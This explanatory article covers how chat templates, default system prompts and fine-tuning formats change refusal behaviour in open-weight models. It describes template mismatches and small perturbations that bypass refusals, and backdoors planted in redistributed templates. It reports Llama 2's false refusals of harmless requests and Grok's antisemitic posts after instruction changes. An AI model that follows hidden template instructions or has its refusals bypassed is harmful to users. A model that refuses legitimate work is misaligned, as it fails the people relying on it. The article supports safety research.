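# How chat templates, system prompts and other packaging change the safety of open-weight language models

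## What ships with a model's weights, and what happens to a message before the model reads it

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are well-known families. The weights make up nearly all of the download, but they aren't enough to run a conversation. They come with a vocabulary, a small program that lays out conversations as text, files of default settings, often a standing instruction to the model, and sometimes code. Whoever runs the model adds an inference engine, the software that loads the weights and computes replies, and perhaps a scaffold, which runs the model through several steps or gives it tools. A model's packaging is everything around the weights that shapes its behaviour.

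The files packaged with a model's weights are tiny by comparison. PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct Files* lists the contents of one mid-sized Qwen model: five weight files totaling 15.4 gigabytes, a 5.6-kilobyte file called `tokenizer_config.json` (which usually contains the program that formats conversations), and 244 bytes of default settings for generating text. Anyone with a text editor can alter the small files without changing the weights. Such a change can still affect whether the model declines a dangerous request, because it alters the text the model receives or how the engine picks words for the reply.

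### From the chat window to the model

When somebody types a question into a chat window, the application adds it to a list of messages, each with a role and content. Hugging Face, which runs the largest platform for open-weight models, lists the common roles in its guide *Chat templates*. They are "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for instructions on how the model should act. The text in the system role is the system prompt. It normally comes from the operator, whoever runs the application, and training teaches the model to treat it as coming from the operator. The list also holds the earlier turns of the conversation, and the engine reformats the whole list for every reply.

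As Hugging Face explains, a language model only continues a sequence of tokens, which are the words, word fragments and symbols in its vocabulary. The chat template turns the list of messages into such a sequence. It is a small program, usually written in the templating language Jinja2, that goes through the messages in order, puts markers around each to show who is speaking, and finishes with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If that last marker is missing, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

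Because the template is a program, it can also add text that nobody typed. Templates add default system prompts this way, by checking whether the message list begins with a system message and inserting one if it doesn't.

A developer's repository stores the chat template in either `tokenizer_config.json` or a separate file, `chat_template.jinja`. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, written for customers who bring their own models to Amazon's cloud, strongly recommends using only one of these to keep behaviour predictable. The developer can change the template at any time, and anyone who republishes the model can change it in their own copy. The operator can override the repository's template. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, for example, documents an option to supply a different one when starting vLLM, which runs models on servers.

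The tokenizer then converts the text into token numbers, each of which stands for one entry in the vocabulary. An ordinary word may be split into several tokens, but the template's markers are mostly special tokens, reserved symbols that the tokenizer never splits, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a May 2026 article by the makers of an inference engine, reports that in Gemma 4, token 105 opens a turn and token 106 closes it. A bare tokenizer does not represent roles, as Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* points out, so only the markers indicate who said what. Tokenizing can also introduce small errors. For example, some tokenizers automatically add a start-of-text marker, so the model gets two if the template has already written one.

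The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the engine uses these probabilities to draw the next token. Sampling settings control the draw. Temperature, for example, sets how often less likely tokens come up. Developers ship their recommended settings in `generation_config.json`, which vLLM applies unless the operator switches this off. The engine adds the new token to the sequence and repeats the process until the model produces the token that ends its turn, then returns the reply to the chat window.

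People who run models on their own machines often get all of these parts in a single file. GGUF, the file format used by the engine llama.cpp, bundles the weights with the vocabulary, the ID numbers of the special tokens and the chat template. According to its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, the file is meant to work without the user adding anything. NobodyWho reports that a recent extension also covers sampling settings. Whoever makes the GGUF file therefore controls nearly everything that would otherwise come from the developer's small files.

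The program that runs a model can ignore the chat template bundled in the model's file. The Python interface to llama.cpp uses the format the programmer has chosen, if there is one, then the template in the file, and if both are missing, the Llama 2 format, according to *What Is the Right Way to Configure GGUF Models?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum. Ollama, another program for running models locally, compares the file's template with 37 stored examples and, if it finds a close match, substitutes one of its own 19 templates. This is how the documentation of *ggufdoctor*, an open-source tool that inspects GGUF templates, describes one 2026 release of Ollama. The same year, a user reported in *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* that Gemma 4 files from several large converters contained the right template, but people who downloaded them through Ollama received a short generic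 one. The user could not tell whether the converters or Hugging Face had caused the problem.

Engines also use different software to run templates, but this seems to matter less. *ggufdoctor*'s developer ran 100 popular templates on seven ordinary conversations, using both llama.cpp's interpreter and the standard Python one, and the resulting text matched every time.

### The same conversation in two formats

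The table shows the text produced from a two-message conversation, in order from top to bottom, with the special tokens described in words. The operator's system message is "Answer in one sentence." and the user's question is "How long should I boil an egg?" The Llama column follows the layout in Meta's prompt-format page, *Llama 3.1*, and the Qwen column follows Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025).

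| Place in the text | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Very beginning | start-of-text marker | nothing |
| Opening of the system turn | the word "system" between two role markers, then a blank line | start-of-turn marker, the word "system", a line break |
| Text from the template itself | "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and "Today Date: 26 Jul 2024" | nothing |
| Text from the operator | "Answer in one sentence." | "Answer in one sentence." |
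| Close of the system turn | end-of-turn marker | end-of-turn marker, a line break |
| User's turn | the word "user" between two role markers, a blank line, the question, end-of-turn marker | start-of-turn marker, the word "user", a line break, the question, end-of-turn marker, a line break |
| Opening of the reply | the word "assistant" between two role markers, then a blank line | start-of-turn marker, the word "assistant", a line break |

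The markers are not interchangeable. A marker that is a single reserved symbol in Llama's vocabulary is processed by Qwen's tokenizer as an ordinary string of punctuation and letters. Hugging Face shows that even two chat models descended from the same Mistral base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, use different markers.

If the operator deletes the system message, the formats diverge further.

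| Model family | System turn with the operator's message | System turn without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | the two date lines, then "Answer in one sentence." | the two date lines alone |
| Qwen2.5 | "Answer in one sentence." | "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." |
| Qwen3 | "Answer in one sentence." | no system turn |

Qwen2.5's default system prompt disappears if the operator writes their own, whereas Llama's date lines stay either way. Qwen3, released in April 2025, has no default system prompt, though Hugging Face observed that it could still name its maker correctly. An operator who relied on Qwen2.5's default and moved to Qwen3 would have lost that instruction without changing any settings.

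### Two lines that an update added to Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and a later update to the template file added the date lines shown in the Llama column. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, a thread on the model's discussion page, yuchenlin compared the output from before and after the update and asked whether the difference was intentional. Another user replied that the implicit prefix was causing "massive headaches".

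The question came up again when rstaruch opened a second thread, *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, on the page of a later Llama model. A member of Meta's organisation answered that the lines were intentional and that the newer model's date came from the clock. Others disputed the claim about the clock, and one wrote in November that the date was still 26 July 2024. A participant traced the change in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to an update described as being about tool use, with no mention of dates, and went back to an older version of the file. Someone from a hosting platform objected that input should be deterministic, since the platform stored and reused the results of earlier computation.

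*chat template.jinja*, a third-party copy of a Llama template, probably explains the frozen date, because it falls back on a fixed value of 26 July 2024. Hugging Face's library gives templates a function that reads the current date, but other software doesn't have to. Where the function did work, chrisjcundy complained in *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?* that the model's outputs now depended on the day. The same weights could therefore receive an outdated date under one program and the current date under another.

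One argument for the update is that it brought the template closer to Meta's own format page, which includes both lines in its basic example, though a few of its tool-use examples leave them out. No one in these threads reports a change in refusals. One participant asked whether removing the lines would affect performance, and nobody supplied a figure. The effect on safety, if any, is unknown. But an operator who downloaded the model before and after the update and sent the same messages each time would have given the model different text with no warning.

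Control over such a file can also rest with surprisingly few people. In *Update for correct tool use system prompt*, a user suspected that the Llama 3.1 template implied the wrong system prompt for tools and tagged the account Rocketknight1 as its probable author. Rocketknight1 confirmed writing the template and promised a decision on whether to change it.

### Why refusals depend on the format

Chat models begin as base models, which learn to continue text of every kind. They are then fine-tuned on conversations marked up in one particular format. During this stage, safety training uses examples with a dangerous request in the user's turn and a refusal in the assistant's turn, and the model learns to refuse after similar text. This doesn't guarantee that it will respond the same way to the same request in another format. Hugging Face tells template writers to match the training format exactly,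 including whitespace, and says mismatches have been "silently harming performance" across the field.

Refusals may be more exposed to this than other abilities. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on replies to harmful requests. It used KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as those probabilities differ. Most of the divergence was in the first few tokens of the reply, where phrases like "I cannot" and "I apologize" occur. When both versions were forced to begin with a refusal, they differed considerably less in how often they went on to produce harmful content. A base model whose reply starts with "I cannot" will mostly continue refusing, because refusals in ordinary text do.

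Those first tokens come directly after the marker that ends the template, so an error in the template's ending would fall right beside the place where safety training had most of its effect. This is an inference, but *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) supports it, finding that a very small departure from the expected format can be enough to get past a model's refusals. The format was also hard to get right at the time, since only four of the eight open models in that study had papers describing the template used in fine-tuning. The models in both studies are old by now, and later ones may be more robust. However, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) still lists format mismatch among the known causes of a model complying with requests it would otherwise refuse.

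Researchers usually report these effects as one of two rates. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and the attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the unwanted behaviour occurs. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests, and the model declines 180, gives harmful help on 12 and answers the other 8 with nonsense. The refusal rate is 180/200, or 90%, and the attack success rate is 12/200, or 6%. The two rates need not add up to 100%. The remainder can be large with faulty packaging, because a wrong template may make a model ramble, which lowers the refusal rate without producing harmful help.

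A refusal rate also means little unless the reader knows which requests it was measured on. Developers want a high rate on harmful requests, but a high rate on harmless ones indicates false refusal, which *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) defines as the mistaken rejection of harmless queries by an overly cautious model. An attack success rate may not measure refusal at all, because in some tests the unwanted behaviour is a wrong answer or a link that an attacker has planted.

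### Whose files people run

Most people who run a model on their own hardware use files made by someone other than the developer. Fogel and colleagues note that developers typically release weights at full precision and leave volunteers and small companies to make the versions that users deploy. These versions exist mainly to make the model smaller. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, and going from 16 bits to about 4 would shrink the Qwen model above from 15.4 gigabytes to roughly 4, which fits on an ordinary laptop. llama.cpp and the programs built on it also need the model in GGUF, while developers mostly work in other formats. Each converted upload carries its own copy of the template.

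In *Trust at Inference Time*, an investigation for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, nearly all of which contained templates. They came from more than 2,500 accounts. By April, Fogel and colleagues had found about 180,000 repositories with over 1.8 million GGUF files and 3,130 distinct chat templates. GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantized models on the platform.

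Many converters edit the template to work around a fault in an engine or to add tool use, and some change it by accident. On 3 September 2026, *ggufdoctor*'s developer surveyed the 400 most-downloaded GGUF repositories, with at most two from any publisher. For 185 of them, the developer could render the same test conversations with both the converted template and the original. The text differed in 26 cases (14.1%, or 26.8% when weighted by downloads). Twenty of the 26 differed on a conversation with tool use, and four of those differed only there, so an operator who tested those four in ordinary chat would not have noticed the change. The survey compared prompts, not replies, so it does not show how many of the differences caused any harm.

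One of the mismatches was in a GGUF file from Qwen itself, so an official label doesn't guarantee a match either. The survey could not assess the other 215 repositories, of which 71 named no original model and 59 named one that no longer exists on the platform. The GGUF specification has fields for a model's source and the person who quantized it, but they are optional, and the converter fills them in.

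*Update tokenizer_config.json to match Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* is a public correction to one republished Qwen model, whose chat template had departed from the developer's. In 2026, ddh0's *misc : prefer ggml-org models in docs and examples* replaced links in the llama.cpp documentation that sent newcomers to outside converters with links to the project's own "known-good" conversions. Outside converters still supply much of what people download, and a malicious one could slip hidden instructions into the template.

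## Default system prompts: Llama 2 in 2023 and Grok in 2025

A default system prompt is one of the easiest parts of a model's packaging to change, because it is usually a few sentences of plain text and an edit takes effect with the next message. In 2023 Meta withdrew the default prompt of its Llama 2 models to reduce refusals of harmless questions. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice traced offensive posts by its chatbot Grok to altered instructions. By the companies' own accounts, neither case involved new weights.

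### Llama 2's safety prompt

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Its example code for the chat models added a system prompt to any conversation that lacked one. The prompt described a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, ruled out harmful, toxic or illegal content, and called for unbiased, positive replies. If a question made no sense, the model was to explain why.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists the same text among the system prompts for its human evaluations. In one evaluation, raters compared two models' answers to more than 4,000 prompts and picked the better one, considering helpfulness, safety and honesty together. ChatGPT came without a system prompt, so the researchers gave it Llama 2's. When they repeated the comparison with no system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2's win rate rose from 36% to 44%. Raters evidently liked ChatGPT's answers better when it had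 the system prompt.

For a separate safety test, Meta collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts, and three raters scored each reply from 1 (a severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful). A reply counted as a violation if most raters gave it a 1 or a 2. Llama 2's violation rate was similar to or lower than those of the other models. Meta does not name a system prompt in its description of this test, but it labels its list of system prompts as being for human evaluations in general, so Llama 2 probably had the safety prompt here too.

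Touvron and colleagues also measured false refusals in versions of the model trained with different amounts of safety data. On ordinary requests, the rate rose from 0.006% (one case) to 0.05% (eight cases) as the safety data increased. On 210 borderline requests, which sounded dangerous but weren't, it rose from 15% to 27%. Llama 2 refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a kind of toffee, treating it as an illegal drug.

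In August 2023, after feedback from users, Meta recommended no longer using the system prompt by default. In a notice in the *Llama 2* code repository, Meta cited "overly broad instructions to be cautious" as one cause of false refusals, and it kept the old prompt as an example for experimentation. Meta based the advice on "evaluation and analysis" but gave no refusal rates with and without the prompt for harmless or harmful requests.

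Meta's researchers had already run into a version of this problem during training. In a technique called context distillation, they put a safety prompt in front of a request, collected the safer answer, and then trained the model to give that answer without the prompt. Trying this on ordinary requests led to more false refusals, so they used it only on adversarial ones. The default prompt, by contrast, went in front of every conversation.

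The change to Meta's code did not reach every copy of the model. *Llama 2 13B chat AWQ*, the page for a quantized version, includes the old safety prompt in the model's template. The publisher of another converted copy removed the prompt and left a space for the operator's own, as *Further update with slight improvements to the prompt template* records. Two people who downloaded different copies of "Llama 2" and followed the instructions on each copy's page could therefore have got different default behaviour.

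### What a published score says about a copy without the prompt

A safety score applies to the weights and the prompt together. If Meta tested Llama 2 with its safety prompt, an operator who followed the August 2023 advice was running a combination that the published score did not cover.

A general safety prompt raised the safety scores that Meta's automated grader gave the model's answers, so removing the prompt probably made its answers less safe. But context distillation had trained part of the prompt's effect into the weights, and the model had plenty of other safety training. The published violation rate is therefore probably too low for a copy without the prompt, but the paper doesn't give enough information to calculate by how much.

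That October, the French developer Mistral AI published a second measurement. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a shorter safety prompt, offered as an optional guardrail. With it on, the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in the test. The paper gives no figure for the model without the safety prompt, so we can't tell how many of the refusals were due to it. Declining all 175 is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%, at 95% confidence.

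Jiang and colleagues used MT-Bench to measure how much the prompt reduced usefulness. MT-Bench is a set of questions with follow-ups, and another model grades the answers out of 10.

| System prompt given to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.84 |
| Mistral's safety prompt | 6.58 |
| Llama 2's safety prompt | 6.38 |

The standard deviation over ten runs was at most 0.07, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. On the same weights, Llama 2's prompt lowered the score nearly twice as much as Mistral's did, which means the wording of a safety prompt matters as well as its presence.

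They also asked both companies' models how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program). With its safety prompt on, Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused on the grounds that harming processes is unethical. It answered correctly with the prompt off, and Mistral's model answered correctly both times. This is a single question chosen by a competitor, but it shows the fault Meta had described appearing when only the prompt changed.

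### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI ran Grok on its own servers, and users on the social network X could not inspect or replace its files. The incidents are still relevant to open-weight models because those models also act on text that the operator puts before the conversation.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a right-wing claim that Musk had circulated, in replies on unrelated subjects. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* describes the episode as brief and says the subjects included a video of a cat drinking water and a question about SpongeBob SquarePants. xAI announced that someone had changed the system prompt against its internal policies. NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update* reports that the company called this "an unauthorized modification" and that many of the posts later disappeared. xAI also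 promised to publish Grok's system prompts, and now has a public repository for them on GitHub.

The July incident followed two changes to Grok's instructions. In the first, around 6 July, xAI edited the published system prompt to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, told Fortune (2025) that changing a system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

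xAI blamed the second change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the model added outdated instructions, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). During the 16 hours the update was live, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any prompting from users. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

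xAI looked for the cause by experimentally removing parts of the instructions, and identified three lines. The first told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, the second to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Only the first sounds risky by itself. xAI concluded that in a thread with hateful posts, the instruction to match the tone led Grok to go along with them when it should have refused.

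xAI's first response was to delete posts and block hate speech before Grok could post it, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported at the time. It then removed the outdated code, restructured the system around it and published the new system prompt.

Publishing the prompts had not exposed the problem. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in the history of its public repository, which staff updated by hand. The prompt published on 8 July therefore differed from the one the model received. The same can happen with an open-weight model if an operator reads one template file but the engine uses another.

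Nearly all of this evidence comes from xAI, which had an interest in describing the fault as a stray piece of code. Outsiders could not run the same weights with and without the three lines, as they could have with an open-weight model. But xAI could correct Grok for everyone at once, while Meta could not remove the old prompt from other people's copies of Llama 2.

Other results from that month suggest limits to what prompts can change. The New York Times tested Grok's political answers as xAI changed its prompt. By 11 July the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, but Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion, The Decoder reported. Its successor, Grok 4, tended to look up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this and announced that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The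 Decoder (2025).

### How far a system prompt can move a safety decision

Neither company published a controlled comparison. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, ran one on a different kind of safety decision. The model acted as an email agent that had to decide, without a human, whether to follow or block the links in a message. The test set contained 1,000 phishing emails, built around real malicious links, and 1,000 legitimate emails. A language model wrote the text of all of them.

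In one experiment, Litvak separately varied the system prompt and the wording of the request that came with each email. Each was either neutral or focused on security. The table gives recall, the share of phishing emails that the agent blocked.

| Model | No security wording | Security wording in the request only | Security wording in the system prompt only | Security wording in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
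| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.8% | 67.4% | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1% | 71.1% | 97.8% | 93.1% |

A security-focused system prompt raised average recall by 32.0 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash (from 60.1% to 92.1%) and by 37.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These main effects are each model's average in the two columns with the prompt minus its average in the two columns without it. The same calculation for the wording of the request gives only 0.9 and 10.6 points, respectively.

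The figure of 0.9 is misleading on its own because two larger effects almost cancelled out. Security wording raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall by 14.6 points under a neutral system prompt but lowered it by 12.8 points under a security prompt. An operator who adds a second warning to an already cautious setup may therefore make it worse.

An agent can reach 100% recall simply by blocking every email, so Litvak also tested 11 models with a range of system prompts and counted how many legitimate emails they blocked. With the most cautious prompt, the models on average let through 7% of phishing emails and blocked 57% of legitimate ones. With a prompt that stressed efficiency, they let through 55% and blocked 26%. With a balanced prompt, both figures were 30%. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini varied the most, letting through under 1% of phishing emails with one prompt and 97% with another.

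More specific instructions did better in some cases. When Litvak told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain, GPT-4o-mini blocked 93.7% of phishing emails and only 3.8% of legitimate ones. However, nearly all the legitimate emails in that test had matching domains, and real ones often don't. The same model blocked 72% of 100 legitimate emails whose domains didn't match. Such narrow instructions also made some good detectors worse. Claude Haiku 4.5's recall fell from 94.6% to 75.4%, apparently because it relied on that one signal and neglected others.

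The experiment shows that a few sentences in the system prompt can matter more than the choice of model, and that an instruction to be careful can cause a great many false alarms. It doesn't show how much Llama 2's refusals depended on its prompt, because it tested fast, inexpensive models, mostly from 2025, and deciding whether an email is phishing is not the same as refusing a dangerous request.

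### Whether to ship a default

The right balance between false refusals and unsafe answers depends on who is using the model. Llama 2's highest false-refusal rates were 0.05% on ordinary requests and 27% on borderline ones. At those rates, an application where 1% of harmless requests are borderline would wrongly refuse about 0.3% of all harmless requests. If 20% are borderline, as they might be at a poison information service, it would wrongly refuse about 5.4%. A default that is barely noticeable in a homework helper could make the same model useless to a toxicologist. The harm from an unsafe answer also varies, and a developer who ships one default for everybody can't know that harm or the share of requests that will be borderline.

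Measuring this trade-off also requires more than counting replies that apologize. *FalseReject (2025)*, a benchmark covering 29 models, has a separate category for safe partial answers, which leave out the harmful part of a request and help with the rest. A two-way count would have to record such an answer as either a refusal or full compliance. *Refuse without Refusal* examines replies that look compliant but do not really help. Its stricter automatic judge came closer to human ratings than an ordinary safety judge did. If a developer removes a cautious default system prompt and the refusal rate falls, some of the apparent improvement may come from these unhelpful replies.

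The main argument for shipping a default is that many operators never write a system prompt. In *Add Default System Prompt*, a contributor to one model proposed moving a general-purpose prompt from the example on the model's page into its chat template, so that users would get it without copying it. A developer can also tune a prompt to a particular model better than most operators can. Litvak's results suggest that this matters, since the same instruction can have much greater drawbacks in one model than in another.

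A default system prompt can also be intended to make a model less cautious. For Llama 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* suggests a system prompt to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. In 2023, Meta had recommended removing a prompt for the same reason.

However, a default prompt is weak protection. As with Qwen2.5, it may disappear when an operator writes their own system prompt, even one about something unrelated to safety, such as a shop's opening hours. A developer can avoid that by building safety rules into the template, but anyone with the files can still delete them, so a default does not stop an operator who wants harmful answers. It can also make the weights look safer than they are if the developer tests the model with the prompt on.

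Relying on a default system prompt for safety seems harder to defend than having one. Losing a short default that sets the model's tone and role does little damage. But if refusals of dangerous requests depend on the default, an operator can lose them by accident and could not learn of this risk from the published safety score. Developers could largely fix this by reporting refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests, with and without the default prompt. Neither Meta in its August 2023 notice nor Mistral in its test of 175 prompts reported all four rates.

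## Fine-tuning: why the template used in training decides how much safety survives

People often train a downloaded chat model further before they deploy it, for example on medical questions or a company's own documents. This fine-tuning can weaken refusals even if the new data is harmless, as Qi and colleagues reported. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) later showed how much the damage depends on the template. People usually keep the same template in training and deployment. Lyu and colleagues instead recommend leaving a safety prompt out during fine-tuning and adding it when people use the model, a method they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing".

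### Five templates, crossed

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using each of five templates. Two templates presented the problem as ordinary text, without the markers that Llama 2 expects around a user's message. The other three included the markers, and of these, one added nothing else, one added a generic introduction to the task, and one added the Llama 2 safety prompt. The researchers used three random seeds for each template and tested every resulting model with all five templates.

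To measure safety, they sent the models direct harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (very harmful). Only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so the rates leave out replies that GPT-4 rated as harmful but below 5. Their own test set, DirectHarm4, has 400 requests in four categories where fine-tuned models tended to fail. It is much harder than AdvBench, an older set of 520 requests. A model trained and tested with the plain chat template had an attack success rate of 11.00% on DirectHarm4 and 0.26% on AdvBench.

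The table shows the results for the plain chat template and the one with the safety prompt.

| Template in fine-tuning | Template in testing | Maths problems solved | Attack success on DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 20.32% | 2.75% |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 6.52% | 0.00% |
| Plain | Plain | 33.39% | 11.00% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.51% | 18.08% |
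| Plain | Safety prompt | 30.00% | 1.08% |
| Safety prompt | Plain | 31.59% | 6.83% |

Fine-tuning with the plain template made the model better at maths but four times as likely to give a very harmful answer. Using the safety prompt in both fine-tuning and testing was worse, with successful attacks rising from none to about 72 in 400. When the prompt was used only in testing, about 4 in 400 attacks succeeded.

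With this protection, maths accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower than when the safety prompt was used throughout. A different safety prompt, with reminders both before and after the user's message, led to higher accuracy and fewer successful attacks. A model trained with the plain template and tested with this prompt solved 31.26% of the problems and had an attack success rate of 0.17%.

The last row of the table suggests that the 1.08% is not due to the safety prompt alone. Taking the safety prompt away from a model trained with it lowered attack success from 18.08% to 6.83%, even though safety prompts make most models more cautious.

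A mismatch does not always help, though. The model trained with the plain template did worse when tested with the generic introduction (20.50%) than with its own template (11.00%). Training with one safety prompt and testing with another also left a noticeable loss of safety. The mismatch that worked was fine-tuning the model without a safety prompt and then deploying it with one.

### Why the mismatch helps, and how far

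Every message in the maths data gets a worked answer, so a model may learn to comply with whatever it receives in that format. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this habit is more likely to appear when the model is tested in the same format it was trained in. If the safety prompt comes before thousands of solved problems during training, it becomes part of a format in which the model always complies. Leaving it out of training gives its earlier association with refusal a better chance of surviving. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers write that they do not yet understand the mechanism well.

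The pattern held for other models and data. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on the same problems, had an attack success rate of 27.00% with the safety prompt in both training and testing, and 4.50% with the prompt only in testing, which lowered accuracy by less than a point. For Llama 2 fine-tuned on OpenOrca, a broad collection of instructions, the rates were 21.50% and 2.50%, though from a single run. On medical conversations the gap was much smaller (3.75% and 1.50%), mainly because training on that data had done little damage to safety.

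A developer could instead stop the fine-tuning early or add examples of refusals to the data. Stopping early gave a worse balance of accuracy and safety than the mismatch did. Adding 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies cut attack success on DirectHarm4 to 2.50%, even when the model saw the safety prompt in both training and testing. The added examples worked less well on 100 requests that began like maths problems and ended with a harmful demand. That model failed on 12% of these requests, compared with 4% for a model that was trained with the same extra examples but saw the safety prompt only in testing.

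Using different templates for training and testing protects less against deliberate attacks. When the researchers added text that an algorithm had optimized to defeat refusals, the model trained with the plain template and tested with the safety prompt complied 15% of the time. The model trained and tested with the plain template complied about 37% of the time, and the original model with the safety prompt complied 2% of the time.

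### Distillation through the chat template

Knowledge distillation is another way to train a model further. A small "student" model learns from example answers and is also trained to match the probabilities a larger "teacher" model gives for each next token. The student is cheaper to run than the teacher. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which compared 32 models, warns that distillation and other training after the initial stage may systematically weaken safety.

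Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested whether the template affects this loss. They distilled three small models that already had safety training, each from a larger model in the same family: Llama 3.2 3B from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B from Gemma 2 9B, and Qwen2.5 3B from Qwen2.5 7B. They trained each small model on a standard set of harmless instructions, either in its family's chat template or as the same text without the special tokens. In the main tests, all requests used the chat template, as they normally would in use.

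The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests that automated judges score.

| Student and benchmark | Before distillation | Distilled without the chat template | Distilled with the chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.72% | 27.36% | 30.86% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% |
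| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 19.18% | 51.36% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.29% | 34.93% | 40.99% |

Distilling through the chat template led to a higher attack success rate than distilling without it in all six comparisons, by 3.5 to 32 percentage points. Leaving the template out did not always preserve safety, as Llama's HarmBench result shows.

The proposed remedy is to distil without the chat template and deploy with it. This resembles Lyu and colleagues' advice but sacrifices more usefulness, which Budathoki and colleagues measured by how closely the students' answers overlapped with reference answers. Distillation through the chat template raised Gemma's score by 7.8 points, and distillation without it by only 1.3. For Llama, the gains were 9.2 and 4.9 points. The students distilled without the template might therefore be safer partly because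 they learned less.

A further experiment suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When half of Gemma's training examples used the chat template, it got nearly all of the gain in usefulness but only about two-thirds of the increase in attack success on SORRY-Bench. The paper concludes that mixing formats never does better than leaving the chat template out, but its figures include an exception. On HarmBench, attacks on Llama succeeded 23.06% of the time with the half-and-half mixture and 29.81% without the template.

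The researchers also gave teacher and student different formats, and concluded that the student's format mattered more. But using the chat template for the student alone raised attack success by at most 2.3 points. The large increases came when both used it, so the combination seems to account for most of the effect. Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench was 39.75% with the template on both sides and 13.44% with it only on the student's. A student may also learn less from a teacher that uses a different format, which would make the mixed arrangements look safer than they are.

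The remedy also depends on the operator using the right template. The Qwen student trained without the chat template had an attack success rate of 57.65% on SORRY-Bench when it was also tested without the template, slightly worse than the 54.09% of the student distilled through the template. More generally, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *ChatBug* that formatting that departs from a model's chat template can weaken its refusals. A developer could follow the remedy exactly and still lose its benefit if someone later converted the model and shipped it with a faulty template.

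### Where the decision to refuse may form

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined six safety-trained models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, they argue that these models decide whether to refuse largely from information gathered at the template's closing markers, which would explain why refusals depend so much on the template.

In these models, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The markers before a user's message therefore can't carry information about the request, but the markers between the message and the reply can. Leong and colleagues call these later markers the template region.

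They first examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes the current one. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length and measured how strongly the last token before the reply attended to the message and to the closing markers. For harmful requests, attention tended to shift from the message to the markers. In one part of Llama 3 8B, for example, it shifted from the word "tea" in the request to the word "assistant" in the template.

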